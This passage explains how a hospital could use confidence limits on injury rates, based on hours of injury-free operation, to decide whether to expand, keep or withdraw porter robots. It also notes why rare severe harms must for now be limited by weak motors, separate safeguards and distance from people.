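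Acceptance also requires a limit on the injury rate, set in advance. Suppose porters doing a certain job in a hospital injure themselves or others 20 times per million hours, and the hospital requires a robot to have a lower rate. If the robot caused no injuries in 150,000 hours near people, the hospital could be 95% confident that it met this requirement. A hundred robots working eight hours a day would complete those hours in about six months. If the upper confidence limit on the robot's injury rate fell below the porters' rate, the hospital could extend its use to more wards. If the lower limit rose above the porters' rate, the hospital should withdraw the robot. If the porters' rate lay between the two limits, it could keep the existing restrictions and continue counting injuries.

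Showing that the robots cause fewer than one serious injury per million hours would take 3 million hours without one. That is more than ten years for the same hundred robots, and no developer will leave a policy unchanged for that long. Until much larger fleets can log that many hours, protection from severe harm has to come mainly from weak motors, separate safeguards and distance from people.
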